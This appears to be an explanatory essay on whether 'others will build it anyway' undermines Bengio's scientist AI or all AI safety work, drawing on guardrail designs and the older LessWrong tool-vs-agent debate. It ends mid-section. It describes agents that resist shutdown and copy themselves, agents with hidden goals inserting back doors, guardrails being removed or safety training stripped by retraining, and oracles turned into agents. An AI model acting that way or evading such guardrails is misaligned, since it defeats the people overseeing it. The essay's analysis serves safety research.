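# Does "others will build it anyway" count against scientist AI alone, or against all AI safety work?

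## What the objection says and what it would have to show

Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a powerful AI system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals. A common objection is that other developers will build dangerous AI anyway, so one harmless system leaves the world in about as much danger as before. The objection seems to apply to other safety work too, since a company that trains its own AI to behave well or postpones a risky release also leaves its rivals free to build dangerous AI. Whether it counts equally against all such work, or especially against scientist AI, depends on exactly what it claims and what its defenders would have to show.

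### Agents, non-agentic AI and scientist AI

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that grows with a system's intelligence, its affordances (the actions open to it) and its goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program is goal-directed because it picks moves that lead to a win, but it can act only on the board. Companies want agents that can do much more. Fortune (2026) mentions systems that book flights, write code, negotiate with other software or replace human workers.

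Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions, without goals of its own and with little or no power to act. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives a simple example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the system, which has no goals concerning the weather and no means of changing it, returns a probability of 0.05.

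Scientist AI is a non-agentic AI design from Bengio and LawZero. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine turns those theories into probabilities for particular claims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) centre the design on a single Predictor. They call it disinterested because its training scores only how well it accounts for a fixed body of data, not what happens after someone acts on its answers. The Predictor could also serve as a guardrail, a separate system that checks an agent's proposed action and blocks it if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

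### The argument and its premises

Bengio has put the objection to himself. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he observed that the world is demanding and building agents with goals, and asked "so how does that help us?" Written out as an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. Other developers can build dangerous agents.
2. They will do so whatever the careful developer does.
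3. The harm from a dangerous agent reaches everyone, including people who had nothing to do with it.

The conclusion is that making or keeping one's own AI safe achieves little.

Hardly anyone disputes that others can build agents, since the leading companies already do. But only a few firms and states can build the most capable ones. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale model of his own design from scratch would take billions of dollars, and he called the hundreds of millions that LawZero hopes to raise "peanuts" compared with the leading companies' resources. The number of possible builders grows much larger whenever one of these firms or states publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run or alter.

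Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper offers a good deal of support for the claim that others will go ahead. It cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars at present value. It also cites military rivalry between states, people's habit of believing whatever makes their own work look good, and a few people who would welcome the replacement of humanity by something more intelligent. These motives make it likely that rivals will build if nothing intervenes, which is a weaker claim than that they will build no matter what the careful developer does. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of the race, and they hope that a safer route to the benefits of AI would make coordination easier. If they are right, the stronger claim is false, because one developer's work would have changed what the others do.

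The premise about harm fits some dangers much better than others. It fits loss of control, because a system that resists shutdown and copies itself would threaten people everywhere. This is why Bengio calls AI safety a "global public good" that no country can secure by itself. The premise does not fit sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which Bengio and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper as a danger to psychologically vulnerable users. A developer that eliminates sycophancy in its own product fully protects its users from it, and no rival can undo that. The objection therefore has force only for catastrophes that spread beyond one developer's customers.

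### Insufficiency, futility and backfire

People who say "others will build it anyway" may mean any of three things, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The insufficiency claim is that safety at one developer is not enough. It requires that others can build dangerous agents, that at least some of them will, and that the harm would reach everyone. It does not require that rivals ignore what the careful developer does. Bengio and colleagues accept the claim in the 2025 paper, where they acknowledge that people may build agents despite the risks and write that technical solutions alone cannot deal with the dangers without legislation and international treaties. The claim is a weak argument against doing the work, because most worthwhile precautions are insufficient on their own.

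The futility claim holds that safety at one developer makes no difference to the total risk. This requires a strong premise about what others will do, namely that the total danger stays the same when one developer stops contributing to it. The backfire claim goes further and holds that safety at one developer raises the total risk, because less careful rivals take its place. Defending it requires everything that futility requires, plus evidence that the replacement is worse than the original.

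### An illustration with five developers

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the claims come apart. Suppose that five developers each carry an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that a given developer causes none is 0.9, and the chance that all five cause none is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.59. The total risk is the remainder, 41%. In general, if the developers carry risks p₁ to p₅,

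total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

| Situation | Chance of no catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| All five developers at 10% | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 41% |
| One becomes perfectly safe and stays in business | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | 34% |
| One leaves and a newcomer at 10% replaces it | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 41% |
| One leaves and a newcomer at 20% replaces it | 0.9⁴ × 0.8 = 0.525 | 47.5% |
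| A method halves the risk at all five | 0.95⁵ = 0.774 | 23% |

If the other four developers change nothing, perfect safety at one developer lowers the total risk from 41% to 34%. This illustrates the insufficiency claim, since risk falls by seven percentage points but remains appalling. Futility and backfire arise only if a newcomer enters who would otherwise have stayed away.

This is a problem for anyone who argues that caution is futile because others will build it "whatever you do." If nothing could change rivals' conduct, they would not step in when a careful developer left. If they do step in, they are responding to what that developer did, and they might respond to other things too. A developer's departure could draw in a careless competitor, and a cheap safety method that works could draw in imitators. Finding out which of these happens takes evidence about actual developers, not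 just the premise that others are reckless.

The futility claim can also hold without any newcomer, in two cases that the example leaves out. First, the five risks may have a common cause. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, and there is a 10% chance that the flaw leads to catastrophe at all of them together, the total risk is 10%, and it stays at 10% after one developer removes the flaw from its own system. Second, the risks may be so high that removing one barely changes the total. With five developers at 90% each, the total is 99.999%, and perfect safety at one of them lowers it to 99.99%. Someone who believes that powerful agents are almost certain to escape control therefore has a reasonable basis for the futility claim without assuming that anyone would be replaced.

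The total is 34% however the safe developer reduced its own risk to zero, provided that the other four developers behave the same way in each case. It might have built a scientist AI instead of an agent, or an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. It might also understand its model's inner workings well enough to catch every danger, or have decided to build nothing. So the arithmetic gives no reason to raise the objection against scientist AI but not against the other approaches.

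Any real difference between kinds of safety work has to come from their effects on other developers. One such effect depends on the alignment tax, which is the capability, speed or money a developer gives up by choosing the safer option. A developer that gives up little can keep its customers and its position in the field, but one that gives up a lot may lose both to a newcomer, and then the less favorable rows of the table apply.

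The other effect is adoption. A modest method can reduce the total risk more than an excellent one if more developers adopt it. If two of the five developers adopt a method that halves their risk, the total falls to about 34%, the same as if one developer were perfectly safe. If all five adopt it, the total falls to 23%.

### Whether one may build it because others would

So far the question has been the strategic one of whether a developer's restraint helps. A developer can also ask whether it is morally acceptable to build something dangerous because others would build it anyway. Philosophers discussed this question long before anyone applied it to AI. Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research,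 but adds, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer, since someone else would always take the job. But he defends consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their outcomes, and he thinks the excuse is hard for a consequentialist to refute.

Glover separates the excuse that an act makes little difference from the excuse that it makes none. He answers the first with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, where each villager has a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one bowl. On the second, troubled by conscience, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage. He also warns against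 what he calls a size illusion. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, illustrates it with famine relief. People correctly think that their gift will not end the famine, then wrongly conclude that it will do nobody any significant good. Someone who calls the effort in the five-developer example pointless because 34% remains makes the same mistake of treating an insufficient effort as a futile one.

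The weapons scientist says that his taking the job makes no difference at all, and Glover responds by looking for side effects. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues. It also leaves the scientist free to campaign against weapons work without seeming a hypocrite, and to do useful research instead. Some effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when people abandon a currency, confidence drops and more people abandon it. He does not claim that side effects always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. On this reasoning, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it.

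The philosopher Bernard Williams held that outcomes are not all that matters. In one of his examples, which Glover discusses, a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives and is told that if he shoots one himself, the others will go free. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller should accept, because a person's integrity depends partly on which deeds are his own. Glover answered that when someone refuses in order to keep his integrity, other people usually suffer for it. Two developers could accept every number in the table and still disagree in the same way about whether either of them may build.

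Even on Glover's own terms, the excuse is weaker for an AI developer than for the scientist. A post in a weapons laboratory is a single vacancy, so whoever takes it keeps somebody else out, but AI development has no fixed number of places. Another dangerous project may add to the total, as each bandit adds to the villagers' loss. A developer who uses this excuse therefore has to show that its project takes the place of another.

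### Questions to put to each case

Four questions bring out how far the objection holds for a particular piece of safety work.

In the example, the work achieves seven points out of 41 if only its author uses it. It would achieve nothing if the danger lay in a flaw that every developer shares.

How much users have to give up for safety affects whether a careful developer can stay in business and whether anyone else would want to follow its example.

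Safety work could reach other developers if they copy a published method or buy a product, whether by choice or because customers or the law require it. A developer can also make a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if, and only if, named others do too. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects a proof of concept to persuade companies to pay for larger versions of scientist AI. He added that governments would find it easier to demand evidence of safety once a safe and competitive system existed.

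A plausible account of how a precaution could spread to other developers is worth little until some of them adopt it. Evidence of what rivals do also needs careful interpretation, because a rival may adopt or ignore a precaution for reasons unrelated to the first developer's example.

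## Scientist AI: a safe system that leaves other developers free

Each of the five developers in the earlier example contributes some danger and could contribute less, whereas LawZero has no dangerous agent to make safe. If it finished a perfectly safe scientist AI tomorrow, it would be a sixth developer with a risk of zero. The chance of no catastrophe would still be 0.9⁵ × 1, or 59%, and the total risk would stay at 41%. A company that now sells agents could lower that risk by switching to scientist AI, but LawZero can lower it only if other developers use its work.

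In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed using scientist AI as a tool for researchers, a guardrail on other systems, and an aid to building safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. These uses require very different things of other developers.

### Theories, probabilities and limits on agency

In the 2025 design, each theory that the world model proposes is a set of causes and effects, written in ordinary or formal language. The theory's weight depends on how well it accounts for the data and how briefly one can state it. Every extra bit of information in the statement halves the weight, so a theory that takes ten more bits than an equally accurate rival gets 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The inference machine, which is a neural network, then answers a question by averaging over the theories:

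probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well, but one implies a 2% chance of serious liver damage and the other a 60% chance. The inference machine should report the average of the two, 31%. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for considering both theories. A model trained that way might settle on the first and confidently report 2%.

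They also argue that an AI system can pose a danger of escaping control only if it has all three of intelligence, goals and means of acting. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. They think removing either the goals or the means of acting should be enough, but they restrict both in case one restriction fails.

Scientist AI is trained only on a fixed body of data, to keep it from developing goals. It keeps no memory between questions, so a plan cannot persist from one to the next. Its only output is a probability. Each consistent question has only one correct probability given the theories, so the system cannot choose among equally good answers for the one with the most useful effect. Some forecasts, such as those about elections, can still influence the event they predict. For these, a user can ask what the probability would be if nobody saw the answer.

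These restrictions apply only to the scientist AI, so a company that trains agents in the usual way can ignore them.

### A research tool

Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle in which scientist AI proposes theories to explain the existing data, a second network suggests experiments, people run them, and the results are added to the data. The second network favours experiments with high information gain, meaning those whose results should best distinguish between the competing theories. In the drug example, a liver test on which the two theories disagree would be more informative than another trial that both predict equally well. Much of this work might need only a model specialised in one branch of science, which would spare a laboratory the expense of a general one.

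A medicine discovered this way would help patients no matter what other developers built, so the objection does not apply to this benefit. It does apply to the further claim that a safe research tool would make the world safer, which depends on governments and companies having less reason to build agents if they could get the cures without them. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, published when LawZero launched in June 2025, Bengio said that a cure for cancer would not be worth having if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions of people with biological weapons.

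The argument may well persuade voters and regulators, but it is less likely to persuade the companies, which, according to TIME, aim to create virtual employees that can do practically any job. A research tool that helps chemists does not replace a product meant to do the work of accountants and programmers, so even if the tool succeeded completely, the companies would still have their largest commercial motive for building agents.

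### A guardrail on other developers' agents

The guardrail is the use that takes the objection most seriously, because it starts from the assumption that others will build agents. As Bengio and colleagues set it out, the check goes like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the guardrail receives the proposal before anything happens.
2. The world model works out the plausible interpretations of the safety rule that the agent is supposed to follow.
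3. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of those interpretations.
4. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the guardrail rejects the action. A simpler AI with narrower powers may then take over, or a person may decide.

In a hypothetical case, a company tells its agent to cut storage costs without harming customers, and the agent proposes deleting old backups. If "harm" means only financial loss, the deletion has a 1% chance of causing it. If "harm" also includes losing family photographs, the chance is 40%. The probability that the deletion violates at least one interpretation is therefore at least 40%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block it. The same guardrail would allow the deletion if it used only the narrow interpretation.

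The Predictor in the 2026 version checks its own answers in a similar way. It compares the risk of harm with and without an answer, so that it does not block answers because of dangers that exist anyway. LawZero describes a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in risk by the logarithm of the odds. If the risk without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, about 42-fold, and their logarithm by about 3.7.

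Withholding an answer is usually harmless, but stopping an agent partway through a task, such as moving a hospital's records, could do damage. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a guardrail on an agent therefore needs a cautious default action, which somebody has to design for each kind of work.

The whole procedure takes place inside the system that runs the agent. The guardrail must receive each proposed action before the agent carries it out and have the power to block it, and only the people who build or run the agent can provide that access and power. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that LawZero must both prove that its system works and convince companies such as OpenAI and Google to use it.

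In the earlier example, suppose the guardrail cuts each developer's risk from 10% to 1%. If all five developers install it, the total risk falls from 41% to about 5%. If one refuses, the total is about 14%, and most of that comes from that developer. In practice, the developer that refuses would probably be less careful than the others to begin with, so the total would be higher still. Even a developer that installs the guardrail chooses the threshold, and one in a hurry could set it so high that the guardrail rarely blocks anything.

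The guardrail is also expensive to run. Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a more capable agent might find ways around it. Bengio stated the same requirement at the launch, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A company would therefore have to run two advanced models instead of one, and would need a better guardrail whenever it released a better agent.

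Still, the 2025 paper claims only that a guardrail would be a valuable line of defence. It says nobody yet knows whether one could guarantee safety against an agent with hidden goals. Stronger guarantees, it says, would probably require restrictions on how the agent itself is built, and it suggests starting with a scientist AI and turning that into an agent. If so, a developer who wanted the best protection would have to replace its agent, a much bigger change than adding a filter.

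### An aid to building safe superintelligence

In the third use, scientists would ask scientist AI whether anyone can design a reliably safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They could trust its answer more than an ordinary agent's, because an agent with goals of its own might suggest code with a back door that human reviewers would miss. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Bengio called using untrusted AI to design its successors "the most crazy, dangerous bet."

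Bengio and colleagues want such an agent because they accept that somebody may build a dangerous system anyway, which is close to the objection itself. They write in their 2025 paper that hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or threaten other countries with a superintelligence that nobody controls. Laws and treaties would make this less likely without ruling it out, so humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it.

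If the defence worked, the harm from one reckless developer's agent would no longer reach everyone, and the objection's third premise would no longer hold. But the defence would have to be ready in time and strong enough to win. A rival that lets its own untrusted agents do the research could build a powerful agent before the defence was ready, and Wiblin reports that the leading companies are trying to automate the design of their next models as soon as possible. Any government could also use this argument to claim that its own superintelligent agent was purely defensive, and its rivals would have little reason to believe it.

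### How others could undo the safety

Turning scientist AI into an agent would take little ingenuity. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that queries scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the results in its next query. The program supplies the goal and the means of acting, and scientist AI supplies the intelligence. Somebody might do this for military or commercial advantage, or without realising they had made an agent. Even without turning scientist AI into an agent, a user could ask it to help design a biological weapon or write propaganda for a particular group of voters. The remedies in the 2025 paper are guardrails, tight security around the system, and law.

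In the Wiblin interview, Bengio said that somebody who wants AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail" or tell the system to fend for itself, and he concluded that "technical safety is not sufficient." *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how bad actors can do the same to models that anyone can alter, either by deleting the code that contains the safety conditions or by retraining the model until its safety training no longer works.

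The five-developer example leaves out one way that scientist AI could backfire. Someone who stole a powerful scientist AI, or a company that downloaded one with published weights, would already have the most difficult part of an agent. The total risk could then rise because a careless developer used the careful developer's work, even if nobody took the careful developer's place. LawZero can limit this danger by guarding its models closely, but secrecy makes it harder for other developers to examine and copy its work.

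Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is even more likely than loss of control. He told Wiblin that he had changed his ranking partly because he now sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control. An honest predictor would not stop such a group and might help it a great deal. He proposes a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, refrain from using it to dominate other countries, and share the benefits. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that LawZero has recruited people with experience in human rights and democratic values to guide its decisions. They may keep LawZero honest, but they can't constrain a government that copies the method. For this danger, the objection that others will build it anyway is correct about scientist AI, and it would apply equally to a perfectly obedient agent.

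### The price of giving up autonomous action

A better reason to treat scientist AI as a special case is that it may be harder to sell than an agent. A company that trains its agent to behave well can still sell that agent, but one that switched to scientist AI in its original form would sell probabilities, and its customers would have to act on them themselves or buy an agent from a competitor. Critics of question-answering AI argued long ago that agents would outcompete tools for this reason. If they are right, scientist AI puts developers at an unusually large commercial disadvantage for a safety measure, and those who adopt it will lose ground to those who don't.

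A developer who builds Scientist AI makes sacrifices in training as well as in the finished product. AI companies now improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. TIME credits this method with raising the best score on a standard test of real software problems from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% in December. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to train the Predictor on the effects of its own outputs, because they think such training produces hidden goals. A developer who followed this rule would give up the method behind some of the industry's fastest gains.

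Bengio answers that the predictor can become an agent and stay safe. He told Wiblin that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose actions based on the answers. For example, a quick repair to a website might have a 90% chance of doing what the user wants, but only a 60% chance of doing so without exposing customers' data. A slower repair might have an 80% chance of achieving both. An agent that chose the action most likely to achieve both goals would choose the slower repair. Bengio said that a modified form of training would give this agent the same kind of guarantees as the predictor.

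If he is right, scientist AI loses most of what makes it special. It becomes another way to build agents that behave well, so customers would no longer have to do without an agent. What is given up for safety then depends on how well and how cheaply those agents work, as with any other alignment method.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warned that asking the system for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. When the user's goal is hard to reconcile with the safety rule, the most promising plan may exploit a loophole in the rule. The agent also works in the same way as the misuse they feared, in which a program keeps asking the system what to do next and then does it. The agent differs in that its question includes a safety goal, but whoever controls the program can leave that goal out.

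Small risks also add up over a long task. If each action carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, a guardrail with a 1% threshold will approve every action, yet a thousand of them carry a 63% chance of disaster. Bengio and colleagues make the general point in the 2026 paper that one must check or assume that a whole series of approved outputs stays safe. An agent that acts thousands of times would need a very strict threshold, and would probably stop more often than its customers would like.

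The 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offers a mathematical guarantee for the Predictor alone. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny, because a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

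A company deciding whether to adopt the method would have to consider that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Tests could show that R is too large, but could not by themselves prove that it is small. The company would also have to convert its training data so that the system learns "this person claimed X" separately from "X is true," and the paper sets out requirements for this conversion but doesn't supply a finished procedure. The guarantee does not extend to agents built around the Predictor, which are the product most companies want. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes agents as a direction of the organisation's current research.

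The release also states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true of the Predictor, it could still be slower than an ordinary agent, more expensive to run, or worse at finishing a job. The accuracy argument also assumes ample data and computing power, so it does not show how the Predictor would compare with ordinary models trained on the same budget.

### Money, time and adoption

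Bengio thinks developers could switch to scientist AI fairly easily. He told 80,000 Hours that they would need to change only the training objective and the way they process the data. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, companies could keep almost all of their present techniques and data, and the resulting models might be both more capable and more honest than today's.

Wiblin objected that if the method produced better models, the companies would be putting more money into it. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand his proposal, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He added that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current approach, so they lack attention more than money. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might gamble on a different approach, since it had less to lose. Bengio found this plausible,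 but neither named a company likely to do so.

Publication of the mathematics in July 2026 removed one of these explanations, though it is too recent to show much. Wiblin's doubt would be easier to answer with test results. LawZero's *Research* page lists the 2025 paper, a non-technical overview of the design, and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. None of them compares a scientist AI with an ordinary model of similar size. The 2026 paper leaves much of the empirical testing to future work, and Bengio told Wiblin in April that LawZero still had to demonstrate honesty without a loss of capability. The case for treating scientist AI differently therefore depends on something not yet measured, which is how much capability is lost in making it safe.

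There is just as little evidence of adoption. LawZero's July release calls scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced systems, but it names no developer that uses it. Infobae reported in January 2026 that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. Bengio has said since the launch that regulation will have to ensure developers adopt safe practices, which suggests he does not expect the product's quality to be enough.

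TRT World reports that LawZero plans to build its proof of concept from existing open models and to seek money for a full-scale version from donors, governments and AI companies. It began with nearly $30 million. The year before, the technology giants had spent roughly $200 billion on AI, by TIME's figures. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, and public funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany followed in September 2026. This should pay for a much more convincing demonstration, but a full-scale model would still cost billions. LawZero therefore depends on others both to fund the full-scale system and to use it.

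Critics whom Wiblin cites doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also say that the leading models are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, that he sees no better path, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into one approach. These are good reasons to fund the work, but they don't show that scientist AI would arrive in time. In a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for a slowdown in AI development, and he made the same request to laboratory staff in an October 2026 letter. A slowdown would give LawZero more time, but only if the other developers agreed to it.

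The 2025 paper contains a partial answer, which Bengio and colleagues call anytime preparedness. They pursue quick and slow projects side by side, so that something is ready whenever the danger becomes acute. The quick project is a guardrail adapted from an existing language model, and the slow one is a scientist AI trained from scratch. But the guardrail, which could be ready soonest, is also less trustworthy, because it inherits the language model's tendency to imitate people. The full design is supposed to avoid that tendency, and Bengio and colleagues want to be rid of it by the time AI reaches human level.

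## The older debate on question-answering AI

More than a decade before Bengio proposed scientist AI, people were debating whether a question-answering AI, which they called an oracle or a tool, could make the world safer. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. They usually had in mind artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Early on, some people objected that others would build agents anyway, and some replied that this objection counts just as heavily against other safety work.

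### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a "Friendly" AI agent whose goals would be good for humanity. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his case for building a tool instead. His example is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. An agent would start with the same calculation but then carry out the best action instead of describing it. In almost all existing software the calculation is a separate step, so Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out the instruction to act. He expected a tool AGI to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and thought it could help researchers design a safe agent if they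 still wanted one.

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of their competitors. He answered that anyone who did this would already be ignoring the conventional wisdom about caution and testing, and would not use the Singularity Institute's theory of friendliness either, because applying it would slow the project down. He concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

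He was right about developers who will accept no delay, because no safety method will influence them. But plenty of developers might accept a precaution that delayed them by a month and refuse one that meant giving up their product. A theory of friendliness might turn out to delay them little enough that they would accept it, whereas a tool by definition can't do what an agent does.

One commenter thought agents were inevitable because people always build what they know they can build, as they did with the atomic bomb. Another pointed out that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, or a nuclear weapon big enough to crack the planet. The first replied that nobody would gain from cracking the planet, while AI could answer questions people have always asked. The prediction then depends on what builders expect to gain, and a developer who became convinced that an agent would kill everyone,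 including its makers, would have much less reason to build one.

The best-known replies to Karnofsky mostly addressed questions other than whether someone else would build an agent anyway. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute treated the proposal as a kind of oracle that makes plans. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), argued that a superintelligent tool's plans would be too complicated for people to judge, so people would have to rely on the tool's summaries. If the tool looked for plans whose summaries people would later endorse, it might choose one that killed everybody and describe it as curing everybody. Armstrong thought a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent. He added that an agent would be more useful for plans involving research and experiments. That is a reason to expect people to build one, but the rest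 of his argument would hold even if no rival existed.

### Gwern's two arguments

The writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case that tool AIs lose out to agent AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). His economic argument starts with how people slow an AI down. If an AI needs a minute to propose a decision and a person needs another minute to approve it, a faster AI can at most double the pair's speed, because approval still takes a minute. Removing the person would also only double the speed at first, but the gain grows as the AI gets faster. Once the AI needs just six seconds, removing the person would cut the time per decision from 66 seconds to six, an elevenfold gain.

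People who work with an AI may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs suggested moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

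Gwern also thinks customers want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor wants profit more than a stock tip. He concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. That pressure has been strong so far. *Aren't AIs Just Tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

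Gwern's other argument is that agents are more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn from and how long to think. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If it tests random temperatures, it might need on the order of a thousand tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

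He gives AlphaGo as a real example. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human Go games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that the human games didn't contain.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decide to only answer questions. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that its gains last long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring. The proof compares only ability, so an agent that answers well while pursuing a hidden goal would still count as at least as good as the tool.

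The intelligence argument also covers many actions that hardly anyone fears. Gwern counts a network's focus on one part of an image as an action, as well as a program's choice of its own training examples. A LessWrong commenter who works in high-frequency trading replied that choosing training examples is very far from full autonomy. A tool can also get some of the benefit of choosing experiments without acting in the world. It could recommend testing the material at 500 degrees and leave a technician to do it. This would be slower, as in the economic argument, but would still take only ten tests.

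If every developer wanted safety more than money and trusted the others to feel the same, Gwern's economic argument would lose its force. People would still be slow, and patients might wait longer for a cure, but no developer would lose customers to a faster rival. His intelligence argument would still hold, because it is about what a system can learn from a given amount of data and computing power, whatever its makers want. Careful developers would therefore have to accept a weaker AI. But the argument would no longer be a reason to expect dangerous agents, because someone would build them only if they wanted the extra ability more than safety, or feared that someone else did.

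### Byrnes's reply

*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) argued that the need for coordination is a reason to favour oracles. Byrnes had low confidence in the argument, which assumed that researchers had already found a way to build an oracle that was capable, honest and not manipulative. He was responding to people who thought the technical problem wasn't worth solving because oracles could never compete.

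Byrnes wrote that if an oracle turned out too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent. Like Karnofsky, he saw the oracle as both an alternative to an agent and a possible way to build one.

His main point was that every safe design leaves people tempted by a more powerful and less safe one. For example, an agent that avoids large effects on the world will achieve less than one without that restriction, and an agent that chooses each step by what its user would approve of will achieve less than one that single-mindedly pursues a goal. Developers will therefore have a reason to try something more dangerous however good the safe AI becomes, and at some point the world will have to agree not to. Byrnes thought the world should stop once AI could provide most of what people want from it, such as new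 technology and help with thinking clearly. He saw no need to go beyond oracles, because they could provide these benefits.

Byrnes then argued that stopping at oracles would make the agreement easier to keep. Once a laboratory has an obedient agent, a rogue employee might only have to delete the code that makes it ask for permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. Byrnes admitted that this barrier was probably not very high and would depend on how the oracle was built and who had access to it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even scientist AI could become an agent with little extra programming, so much of the barrier has to come from controlling access.

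The agreement would also have a clear rule that an AGI may "output pixels onto a screen" and do nothing else. An outside inspector would have some chance of checking this by looking at what the system is connected to. If agents were legal, inspectors would have to decide how small an agent's effects must be, and developers could argue about every case. Byrnes claimed only that his rule would be easier to enforce than the alternatives, not that it would be easy to enforce worldwide and forever or that it would remove every danger.

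Byrnes ended with an argument that he called a cop-out, though he admitted that it contained some truth. He suggested that oracles might only have to work until better AI has made all present thinking about the problem obsolete, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had suggested about safety methods.

### Whether the rule would hold

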